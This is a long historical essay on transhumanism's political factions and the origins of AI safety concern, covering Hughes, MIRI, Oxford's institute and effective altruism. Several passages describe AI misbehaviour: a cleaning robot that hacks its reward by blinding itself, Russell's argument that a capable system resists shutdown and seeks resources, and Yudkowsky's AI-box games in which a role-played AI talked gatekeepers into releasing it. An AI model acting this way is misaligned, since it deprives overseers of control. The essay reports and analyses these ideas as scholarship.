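Hughes and other technoprogressives argue that transhumanism always contained a democratic left, a libertarian right and a singularitarian wing, and so never had a single politics. They see today's conflict over AI as a continuation of an old quarrel among these groups. Hughes and Eli Sennesh cite this history to argue against the TESCREAL label, including on the podcast Bungacast, where they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

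The left-wing tradition is older than the libertarian movement. The Marxist biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted genetic enhancement and artificial wombs in 1923, and the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal proposed a brain prosthesis in 1929. Hughes places both in a tradition going back to Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who expected reason to defeat slavery, tyranny and eventually death. If he is right, the Extropians' hostility to government was a late addition to transhumanism. But Haldane and Bernal show only that these ideas are compatible with socialism. The left turned against technology after the war, which separates the two men from the modern movement, so a claim that they shaped it needs evidence of a traceable link, as the same claim about Huxley does.

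### The quarrel over government

The evidence is much better for the years around 2000. In January 2002 Hughes told Max More that he had voiced democratic socialist views on the Extropians' list for eight years and had been "routinely flamed". Lee Daniel Crocker, another subscriber, replied that left-wing views had often appeared on the list and people had often criticised them, and that this was the point of having a discussion.

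One Extropian tried to define the difference between the two sides. On this account, libertarians think people may do what they like with technology as long as they don't harm others, so transhumanists who aren't libertarians must think society may restrict even enhancements that harm nobody else. This was not quite fair to Hughes, who wanted regulators to check that treatments were safe and then stay neutral about what adults used them for. He differed from the libertarians at least as much over public money. In a talk published as *Democratic Transhumanism*, Hughes (2006) said that everyone should have access to enhancement before the Singularity, when "all the cards are thrown up in the air", because otherwise the new order might be unequal.

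Hughes disagreed with the singularitarians about whether politics could affect the outcome. He thought they had given up on governments as too slow and put their hopes in a few programmers who would build a friendly superintelligence. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, accepted that AI might advance rapidly but thought singularitarians overestimated the chance of a "hard take-off", in which a machine becomes vastly more capable than people almost at once. He expected social effects to accumulate over time, giving democracies a chance to respond.

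Hughes also asked his readers whether they would support international police action against unsafe AI, like that which states had attempted against weapons of mass destruction. He raised the possibility of building switches into the internet that could contain a dangerous system. He noted that the precedents for police action included the invasion of Iraq, and that such switches would also help a government like China's control its citizens. Hughes wasn't proposing a programme, but people who want governments to restrain AI still have to answer his questions.

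### Counting the left

In 2012 Hughes supported his account with 2003, 2005 and 2007 surveys of the World Transhumanist Association's members. He reported that left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, and that 16% of respondents in 2007 called themselves technoprogressive.

He had earlier used the first two surveys to make nearly the opposite point. When critics called the WTA a socialist organisation, Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, published the figures to show that it was nothing of the kind. He was then its executive director and had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980. His categories reduce to these groups:

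| How members described their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, Greens, social democrats, US-style liberals and radicals | 21% | 21% |
| Conservatives, Christian democrats and far right | 4% | 2% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Advocates of a future political system ("upwingers") | 8% | 10% |
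| Other or not political | 24% | 19% |

The whole left made up 35% of members in the 2003 survey and 38% in the 2005 survey, against 27% and 24% for libertarians and conservatives together. The left had a clear lead, but the ratio was closer to three to two than two to one. Reaching two to one depends mainly on leaving out the European liberals, who made up 6% of members in 2003 and 7% in 2005. Hughes counts them as libertarians in his table, although they are usually milder than the American kind. Without them, the left leads by more than two to one in 2005, but in 2003 it does so only if one also leaves out the conservatives. More than a third of members in both years belonged to neither side.

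Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a picture of transhumanism as a libertarian movement with a few left-wing members. But they measure how ordinary members described themselves, which is a poor guide to who ran the organisations or had money to spend. Hughes's account of what happened in 2009 is about the people who had that control and money.

### The board election of January 2009

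According to Hughes, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the WTA, which by then used the name Humanity+. He says they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a leader of the effort to found self-governing cities at sea, and went on to dominate the movement with the help of Peter Thiel's money. Hughes was a leading figure on the losing side, so his account needs checking against the election itself.

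*January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), a notice from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an affiliate, invited any member who had paid dues to stand and vote. It asked candidates to send their statements to Hughes, the board's secretary. Seven seats were open. The five candidates with the most votes would serve for two years, and the next two would serve for one.

Members chose eight people, whom the affiliate named in *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra won the longer terms. Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder won one-year terms, so if the board followed its own rules, Friedman finished outside the top five.

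The result was not a complete victory for Hughes's opponents. Four of the eight belonged to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank that Hughes and Bostrom had founded: Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder (IEET, 2010). However, IEET membership did not make someone a socialist, and Goertzel, an AI researcher, could as easily count as a singularitarian.

Friedman and his allies may still have organised a campaign, which would have broken no rule. Some libertarians certainly disliked the direction Humanity+ had taken. During the voting, *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, complained that the organisation gave too much attention to "policy, government, control". It preferred "freedom, and getting things done directly", but conceded that the new strategy would appeal to many people. The post criticises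 the organisation's policy but is not evidence of a plan to capture the board.

Hughes also stayed in office for another year. In an August 2009 press release, he welcomed the technology entrepreneur Alex Lightman as the new executive director and said the organisation was "thrilled". James Clement, the publisher of the association's magazine, forwarded the release to the Extropians' list. Such language is routine in press releases and may not reflect what Hughes thought, but he was still the organisation's secretary that December, when he collected candidacies for the next election.

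The break came in January 2010, when Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder left the board, although Dvorsky had won a two-year term only a year earlier. Goertzel became chair. A reader of the IEET's announcement called it a formal "divorce" and hoped that Humanity+ would return to "radical and visionary futurism". But Natasha Vita-More, a candidate for one of the empty seats, was a former president of the Extropy Institute and by then also a fellow of the IEET.

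Hughes is therefore right that the left's leading organisers were gone within about a year. But the 2009 election results don't show that voters removed them, and Hughes had begun to withdraw much earlier. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), he resigned as executive director in November 2006 mainly to give more time to the IEET.

### The financial crisis and the end of the third axis

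Hughes connects the break to the financial crisis of 2008. He argues that left-wing and libertarian transhumanists had been able to work together because they thought the new politics of biotechnology mattered as much as the old politics of economics. They could disagree about taxes and still oppose Kass and Fukuyama together. The crisis made inequality and austerity urgent again, and it made some left-wing transhumanists less patient with wealthy investors and with people who expected the Singularity to solve every social problem.

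The dates fit, but members had been arguing about socialism for years before the crash, and the complaint on Fight Aging! was about government in general. The crisis probably made an existing quarrel harder to set aside. Kass's council also lost its importance when President Bush left office in January 2009, so the two wings lost a shared opponent that had given them a reason to cooperate.

The crisis later led Hughes to abandon his theory of a third political axis. Hughes (2020) wrote in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* that the three-dimensional map still fit intellectuals but not voters. Public attitudes to science had come to follow culture-war divisions. The left accepted climate science and supported research on embryonic stem cells, while much of the right rejected both, and in 2020 even wearing a mask against Covid-19 became a partisan act. Attitudes also varied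 with education. In a 2018 survey, 38% of Americans with postgraduate education thought automation had helped workers in general, compared with 19% of those without a college degree. Hughes concluded that optimism about technology now belonged to the educated, culturally progressive side.

AI has not fit this pattern well. The Tech Right is enthusiastic about technology and allied with Trump, and by 2026 progressives and conservative populists were opposing the same data centres. Hughes may have treated trust in science and enthusiasm for new technology as one attitude, but a voter can trust scientists on vaccines or the climate and still object to what a company plans to build.

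Hughes's later work places more emphasis on ownership. The Technoprogressive Declaration, which he and others issued in Paris in 2014, called for well-regulated technology, a guaranteed income and cooperation with movements working to reduce existential risks. When he reprinted it ten years later in the IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, he added a programme for AI. He argued that the public deserves a say in how language models operate and a share of the profits, because the models were trained on the work of billions of people. He called the European Union's AI rules a good start and proposed experiments with running the most powerful models as public property or public utilities.

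Hughes (2026) updated this position in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, presented at a conference in London on 19 and 20 September 2026. He accused Thiel, Andreessen and Elon Musk of promoting "technofascism", in which the owners of technology companies escape democratic control. He also rejected "market accelerationism", which he defined as the claim that profit-driven progress corrects itself or automatically does good. He criticized his own side almost as harshly, arguing that a left that offers working people only lower consumption and stagnation leaves billionaires as the only ones promising abundant energy and longer lives.

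### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, who had helped popularise the word "technoprogressive", thought Hughes's left-wing transhumanism was largely an illusion. The two men agreed on much of economic policy, and in 2005 they sat on the same conference panel about basic income. But Carrico thought very few transhumanists shared Hughes's interest in a basic income and that more would attack it as socialism. He also thought Hughes treated the singularitarians as a fringe when most transhumanists believed some version of their story.

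Carrico's deeper objection was to the idea of a movement for technology in general. He argued that a technology's effects on people depend on who owns it, who regulates it and who bears the risks, so socialists and free-market libertarians who campaign together for "technology" are campaigning for different things. He expected those who already had money and power to benefit. He accepted that Hughes was sincere, but accused him of making a reactionary movement look more democratic than it was.

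The surveys count against part of this view, since more than a third of the WTA's members placed themselves on the left, which is not a tiny minority. Those members may not all have supported a basic income, however. The whole movement was also small, as Carrico (2007) pointed out in *democracy at thetranshumapalooza*. The WTA had almost 5,000 members at the time, and about 800 of those members were technoprogressives if the people who answered its survey that year were typical.

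The evidence on the singularitarians is mixed. Reynolds (2008) reported in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents to the WTA's third survey expected new technology to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". That was a large minority, but not the majority Carrico described. The IEET's readers were closer to his description. The IEET found that 48% of the more than 400 readers who answered a 2013 survey identified as technoprogressive, and that 63% of those supported singularitarianism. Another 14% of the technoprogressives chose a label from the libertarian right. The institute had helped to blur the term "technoprogressive", since its *What is a Technoprogressive?* offered a loose reading of it as "technology aware" plus "politically progressive".

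Hughes's own history gives Carrico his best argument. In 2002 Hughes wanted the WTA to be "a very broad tent", and the Extropy Institute accepted his invitation to join as an affiliate. Ten years later he complained that libertarians and singularitarians had taken over the organisation he had worked to make respectable.

### Libertarians on both sides of the AI dispute

The old quarrel closely matches some of today's disputes. Hughes and the accelerationists disagree about whether the state should regulate AI companies, tax them or own their products, and transhumanists had much the same argument about gene therapy in 2002. The split between accelerationists and people who fear AI is harder to explain this way. In his 2009 account, Hughes put the singularitarians and the libertarians on the same side, and he included both Thiel and Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel helped fund. Yudkowsky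 now wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Hughes names Thiel among the leaders of technofascism. Bostrom, whose work on existential risk shaped the safety camp, left the Humanity+ board together with Hughes.

Libertarian principles can lead to either position, depending on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. The Extropian who described the dispute in 2002 held that people may do as they like if they do not harm others. This principle permits a memory-enhancing drug, and also an AI system that is only a useful product. But if the system might kill everyone, building it is no longer a private choice, and a consistent libertarian could support a ban.

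Public ownership doesn't settle that question either. The IEET's agenda lists artificial general intelligence among the "moonshot opportunities" that government could pursue, alongside reversing ageing and exploring space. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control such a system would object to it being built in a public laboratory as much as in a private one. Hughes could answer that the pursuit of profit makes companies reckless, so a public owner would take more care. That is plausible when companies compete, but governments also race one another, as they did with nuclear weapons.

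Belief in a coming Singularity did not divide transhumanists neatly into left and right. In the 2013 survey, 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order had long appealed to revolutionaries.

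## The view that concern about AI has its own origins

Gebru, Torres and Hughes look for the sources of the AI debate among transhumanists. A rival account holds that people would worry about powerful machines even if the transhumanist movement had never existed, because the worry follows from what such machines can do. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, offer a moderate version. They trace the problems the safety camp works on to mid-twentieth-century control theory, but add that many people now working on them belong to a community that formed around existential risk and may be younger than the problems.

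### Warnings from 1863 to 1965

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter, which is partly a joke, applies Darwin's new theory to machinery. He argued that people keep the machines that serve them best and give them more and more power to regulate themselves, so machines improve far faster than animals. Butler concluded that they would eventually rule, and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected them to treat us kindly, since they would need us to repair and reproduce them, but still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

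Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 talk. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars disagree about how serious he was, since he enjoyed teasing intellectuals who thought no machine could rival them.

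The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought people had been too quick to dismiss Butler. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made an argument very close to that of today's safety researchers. He started from checkers programs that learned to beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. A machine can therefore do things its maker did not foresee, and it may act too fast for its maker to understand a mistake in time to correct it. In that case, its maker has to give it the right purpose at the start. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. He also imagined a military machine, trained on war games, that might win on points in a war the nation did not survive.

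In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, argued that machines might far surpass people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Gizmodo points out that quotations usually drop his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also drop his opening sentence, in which he wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

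These men wrote decades before the first issue of *Extropy*, and they were linked to one another. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler, and Good was Turing's colleague. But transhumanists drew on them too. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which singularitarians read closely. If a computer scientist and a singularitarian make the same argument today, both may have taken it from Good.

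The early warnings had little practical effect. In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss the dangers, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. Nobody founded an organisation to work on the problem full-time until Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute in 2000. The worry clearly arose without organised transhumanism, but a field of research might not have.

### Stuart Russell's reasons

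Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, did much to make the worry respectable. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values, because its objective does not penalise this. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible for them. A car programmed only to minimise journey time, for example, would not slow down for a school. Like Wiener, Russell compared the problem to the sorcerer's apprentice.

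Russell next argues that a capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as he put it in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he worries that the system would make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that doesn't quite match human values. It doesn't need to be conscious or hostile to do so. Russell blames AI researchers' habit of taking the objective as given and studying only how to achieve it, which they share with economists, statisticians and control theorists.

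Russell drew partly on other people's work and said so. In an answer for the website Edge, he credited Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, among others, with explaining how misaligned values could lead to "species-ending problems". When Wolchover (2015) interviewed him for Quanta Magazine, he illustrated the danger with an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the planet with them. A commenter on *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, noted that Russell's 2009 textbook already mentioned Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

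Russell also had reasons from his own field. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. Russell later proposed this as one way to teach machines human values. In his Edge answer, he added that household robots and self-driving cars would need a good share of those values in any case. Bostrom influenced Russell, but Russell's argument does not depend on the belief that humanity would lose something immense by never becoming posthuman, so someone who wants human beings to stay exactly as they are could accept all of it.

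### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave machine learning researchers a list of problems they could start on at once. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

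- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and no designer can list everything it should leave alone.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
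- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh cleaning materials in an office.

Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the long-term dangers of AI, but wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents. They thought invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) instead traces AI safety to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes the 2016 paper as turning their concerns into technical work. This account is too simple, because the five problems have different histories.

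Distributional shift came from statistics. Suppose that accented speech makes up 1% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser but 10% of the speech it processes in use. If the relation between sounds and words is the same in both settings, a statistician can correct for the difference by counting each accented recording ten times. In general, the weight for an input *x* is p\*(x)/p₀(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a version of this method in 2000. It works badly when the two settings differ greatly, and nobody can check its main assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so safety researchers still work on the problem. None of this work required a theory of superintelligence, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of test environments for learning programs, likewise credits distributional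 shift and safe exploration to earlier technical work.

Reward hacking has a more mixed history. Amodei and colleagues described it as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward, and noted that Yudkowsky's institute had studied that problem. But they also cited the economist Charles Goodhart, known for observing that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. They cited a 2002 experiment too, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator and instead got a circuit that acted as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. Engineers had therefore met the problem in practice, independently of what futurists wrote about it.

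The example that best supports Roytburg and Miller's argument is negative side effects. Amodei and colleagues found little earlier work on this problem in machine learning, and cited an informal 2012 discussion by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute. But in 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had urged their fellow AI researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans.

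### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, began to warn the public in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines were 30 to 50 years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer thought so. He had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can learn separately and then share everything they learn.

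Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues cite a later essay of his for the worry that AI capabilities are growing at an unpredictable pace while nobody knows how to make an AI's goals compatible with human ones, and for the fear that powerful people could use such systems against everyone else.

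Neither man mentions a posthuman future among his reasons, and both changed their minds as the technology improved. But Hinton had known about Bostrom's concerns for years. In 2015 the New Yorker reported a conversation in which he told Bostrom that he expected AI to reach human level no sooner than 2070, and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Evidently Bostrom's arguments had not persuaded him that the matter was urgent. They may still have affected how he interpreted the new systems, so the timing of his warning doesn't prove that he reached his view independently.

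### When an idea's origin matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. If Russell is right that a badly specified goal can lead a capable machine to do harm, he would be right even if he had learned it from a eugenicist. Likewise, Wiener's distinguished career does not make today's safety researchers correct.

The origin of a claim matters more when people accept it on trust. Warnings from Russell, Hinton and Bengio would count for less if all three men had repeated the same book than if they had reached their judgements separately. *Book Review* (2020), a post on the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, welcomed Russell's *Human Compatible* partly as "crystallized proof" that top scientists took AI safety seriously. The book is somewhat weaker proof if Russell got part of his argument from the community that was now citing him. His endorsement is still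 some evidence for the argument, since he knew enough about AI to reject a bad one.

The people who start a field can also influence which questions it asks. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complains that writers since Yudkowsky have asked whether a superintelligence will be friendly or hostile, and have treated this as a technical matter of programming its goals. Pueyo, an ecologist who wants rich economies to shrink, supposes instead that engineers have solved that problem and that firms use superintelligence in a lightly regulated market. He writes the earnings that firms keep as

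RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

where F is output, w·L is the wage bill, i·K is what firms pay the owners of capital, δ·K is depreciation and g is net taxes. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. Competition would therefore push down wages, and eventually payments to owners as well. Machines could serve their firms perfectly and still leave nearly everyone worse off, including the rich.

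Pueyo's scenario depends on his assumption that governments would let this happen, but he raises a question that work on programming an AI's goals leaves out. He is less convincing about why researchers left it out. Wiener and Russell also focus on the purpose people give a machine, and engineers tend to treat problems as engineering problems whether or not they have read Yudkowsky. Pueyo shows that someone with no sympathy for transhumanist hopes can take superintelligence seriously, although he relies heavily on Bostrom's book to describe it.

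Some of the safety camp's claims can be tested directly, while others depend more on people's prior beliefs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that two learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed on problems where that reward did not match what the designers wanted. Anyone can rerun the programs to check this. If the result replicates, even a critic of transhumanism has to accept it, and a respectable origin is no defense if it doesn't. Prior beliefs have more influence on what people conclude about more powerful systems from such small, artificial environments.

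Suppose a charity must choose between malaria nets and a project that would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. The project would save 8,000 lives on average if the charity counts only the eight billion people alive today, and another million if it also counts a trillion future people. No experiment can settle whether to count them. Concern for future generations is much older than transhumanism, so counting them isn't by itself evidence that the charity's thinking descends from it. But if the charity reaches its trillion by including minds that run on computers, or considers it a disaster if people survive without ever becoming posthuman, it has probably inherited a premise from transhumanism that it should examine.

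Bristow and colleagues suggest separating such premises from the rest by using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. AI safety is a concept that almost anyone can support. The belief that humanity should build artificial general intelligence and settle the stars with its help belongs to one conception of AI safety, and people can reject that belief without giving up the concept.

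### What would count against independent origins

The claim that concern about AI has its own origins would be hard to defend if nobody could explain the field's agenda without its transhumanist founders, and some of the work already can't be explained without them. Amodei and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's institute with papers on idealised decision theory and on cooperation between programs that reason about one another. They describe the institute's work as more philosophical than their own and say it had paid little attention to modern machine learning. Engineers trying to fix a speech recogniser would have had little reason to start with those topics.

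A historian could test the rest of the agenda by looking at what researchers wrote before they had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Distributional shift passes this test easily, and Bird and Layzell's radio is good evidence for reward hacking. If early papers on side effects or on machines that resist being switched off nearly always traced back to the same few futurists, that would count against the view. Wiener's 1960 article would not be enough to answer this objection, because a warning that few researchers acted on for forty years can't explain why so many took up the problem after 2014.

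## Which people and organisations passed from transhumanism into AI

The first people to work full time on the dangers of intelligent machines had met as transhumanists. They moved from email lists to a research institute in the United States and another in Oxford, then reached a wider public through a website and a group of charities. Gebru and Torres mean this history when they write of overlapping communities, and most of it is easy to document. How much the history explains depends on what the founders of each organisation wanted and whom they later hired.

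### The email lists and the WTA

The Extropy Institute ran its mailing list to discuss Max More's extropian principles, and AI was one of many subjects, alongside ageing, nanotechnology and government. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17. On 1 January 2000 he sent the Extropians and two other lists a plan to bring about the Singularity, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that draws on tax returns and archived web pages. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' list, and Atkins became one of his first backers.

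Yudkowsky's own mailing list, SL4, opened in February 2000 for people interested in transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the level he gave the Singularity on his scale of how strange a future people can contemplate calmly. The designer babies that Kass and Hughes would soon be arguing about ranked lower, since he put major genetic engineering at level two.

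Bostrom and Pearce's World Transhumanist Association (WTA) gave people interested in AI a place to meet, although AI risk never displaced enhancement as its focus. Yudkowsky's institute sponsored the association's annual conferences in 2004 and 2005, and by then Bostrom was building his own research institute. In a memoir for Gizmodo, George Dvorsky, who organised the 2004 conference, quotes Anders Sandberg's view that the transhumanist groups mattered mainly as "intellectual salons" where people found problems they later worked on professionally. Some of those problems lay outside AI. Sandberg also mentions transhumanists who laid the groundwork for cryptocurrency, and Dvorsky now writes mostly about spaceflight.

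### The Singularity Institute's tax returns

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. It had no programme of biological enhancement for AI risk to displace. It did have a plan to build an AI, and it gave that plan up slowly. American charities state their main purpose on their tax returns, and Timelines reproduces the institute's wording:

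- **2000 to 2006:** "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence."
- **2007 to 2009:** to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and foster a community of researchers.
- **2010 to 2012:** to "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology.
- **2013 to 2015:** to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact".

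The founders meant the original purpose literally. In July 2001 they launched Flare, a programming language to help create the AI, and they cancelled it in 2003. But they had thought about safety from the beginning. In 2001 Yudkowsky announced the Singularity Institute's tax-exempt status in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, where he defined Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence" and said the Singularity Institute was starting to promote it to other AI projects.

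Yudkowsky became more worried between 2000 and 2003, when he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2002 he began to test whether people could keep such a machine confined. He played an AI locked in a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. The gatekeeper released him in both of that year's experiments and in a third in 2005. Three games between people who knew each other's interests are weak evidence about real machines, but they show that he was now thinking about how to contain a superintelligence as well as how to build one.

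The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's tax returns show no clean break between accelerating AI and working on its risks, although an encyclopedia article, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, says that it began with the first aim and has concentrated on the second since 2005. The returns included the word "Friendly" in 2000, and the institute was still paying to build AI in 2008. It made Ben Goertzel its director of research in 2007 and gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. In its 2013 statement, the institute still said it might, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself. Because it kept reporting this to the tax authorities, it is unlikely that the institute was using safety as a disguise.

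In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that April it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Later still, it called on everyone else to stop building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to a scornful New Statesman article (2025), Yudkowsky had "dramatically changed his mind" since the early 2000s. He had changed his mind about whether anyone should build superhuman AI soon, but he kept the singularitarian belief that its arrival would decide humanity's future.

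### Enhancement and AI at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology writer James Martin. The institute said on its first website that it would study how new technologies "may change human beings and transform the human condition", a description that also fits what transhumanists discuss. By October 2008 the institute's website mentioned only "big picture questions for humanity".

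*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history of the institute. Sandberg had been a regular on the Extropians' list and was still at the institute when it closed, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. According to him, the institute's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers studied the ethics of cognitive enhancement, such as using drugs to improve memory or attention.

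They produced many of the standard academic defences of enhancement. Bostrom and Toby Ord, for example, proposed a "reversal test" for people who object to raising a trait such as intelligence. If those people would not prefer to lower the trait either, they need to explain why its present level is the best one.

The institute began turning to AI in 2009. Bostrom was writing a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011, and in 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical safety. Meanwhile, its work on enhancement was winding down. Sandberg says this was because enhancement seemed likely to matter much less than AI in the coming years, and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. Some members remained interested in enhancement,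 and Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence in 2014.

Sandberg's account of the early finances doesn't fit Gleiberman's theory that safety served as cover for enhancement. He recalls that researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", delivering what the ENHANCE grant required while keeping time for questions that interested them more. If he is right, enhancement was the respectable subject in 2006 and helped pay for research on extinction. Hindsight may have influenced him, since AI had made the institute famous by 2024 and an insider might prefer to remember the earlier work as a detour. But Bostrom had already ranked superintelligence near the top of his list of existential risks in 2002, before the institute was founded.

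Bostrom kept his ties with transhumanists after he moved into AI. In a recording from October 2011, shared in the LessWrong post *New Q&A by Nick Bostrom*, he answered questions from the Oxford Transhumanists about existential risk and AI.

### LessWrong and effective altruism

In November 2006 the Oxford institute helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong in February 2009. Its stated purpose was "refining the art of human rationality", but it also helped Yudkowsky's own institute, SIAI, to recruit. He had told the SL4 list in 2003 that he hoped a book on rationality would attract the brilliant programmers SIAI needed. In its review of 2009, SIAI called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

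Not everyone this attracted came from the enhancement movement. *everything-list and the Singularity* is an invitation to LessWrong readers from the founder of another email list, which discussed the theory that all possible universes exist. He had found that many people at the Singularity Institute had followed his list for years, and he saw a strong correlation between interest in that theory and interest in the Singularity. A taste for abstract argument may have brought such people to AI, even if they had no interest in enhancements such as memory pills.

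The effective altruists started with charity rather than human enhancement. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund to start GiveWell in 2007 because they wanted to know which charities accomplished the most. At Oxford, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill asked the same question about global poverty. Ord showed that some health programmes achieve many times as much per dollar as others, so a donor who doesn't compare them could lose 99% of the possible benefit. When effective altruists encountered AI risk, they weighed it against problems such as malaria.

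The subject reached GiveWell through readers who had asked several times whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer admitted to knowing the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. GiveWell liked how people in Vassar's community reasoned about charity, and the post praised those who "think critically and analytically about how to accomplish as much good as possible".

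Karnofsky investigated further in May 2011 by telephoning Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype and donated to the institute. Dario Amodei, who would later lead the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss whether the institute had produced anything useful. Tallinn said he knew little about its research, and thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. It was the first group to alert him to it.

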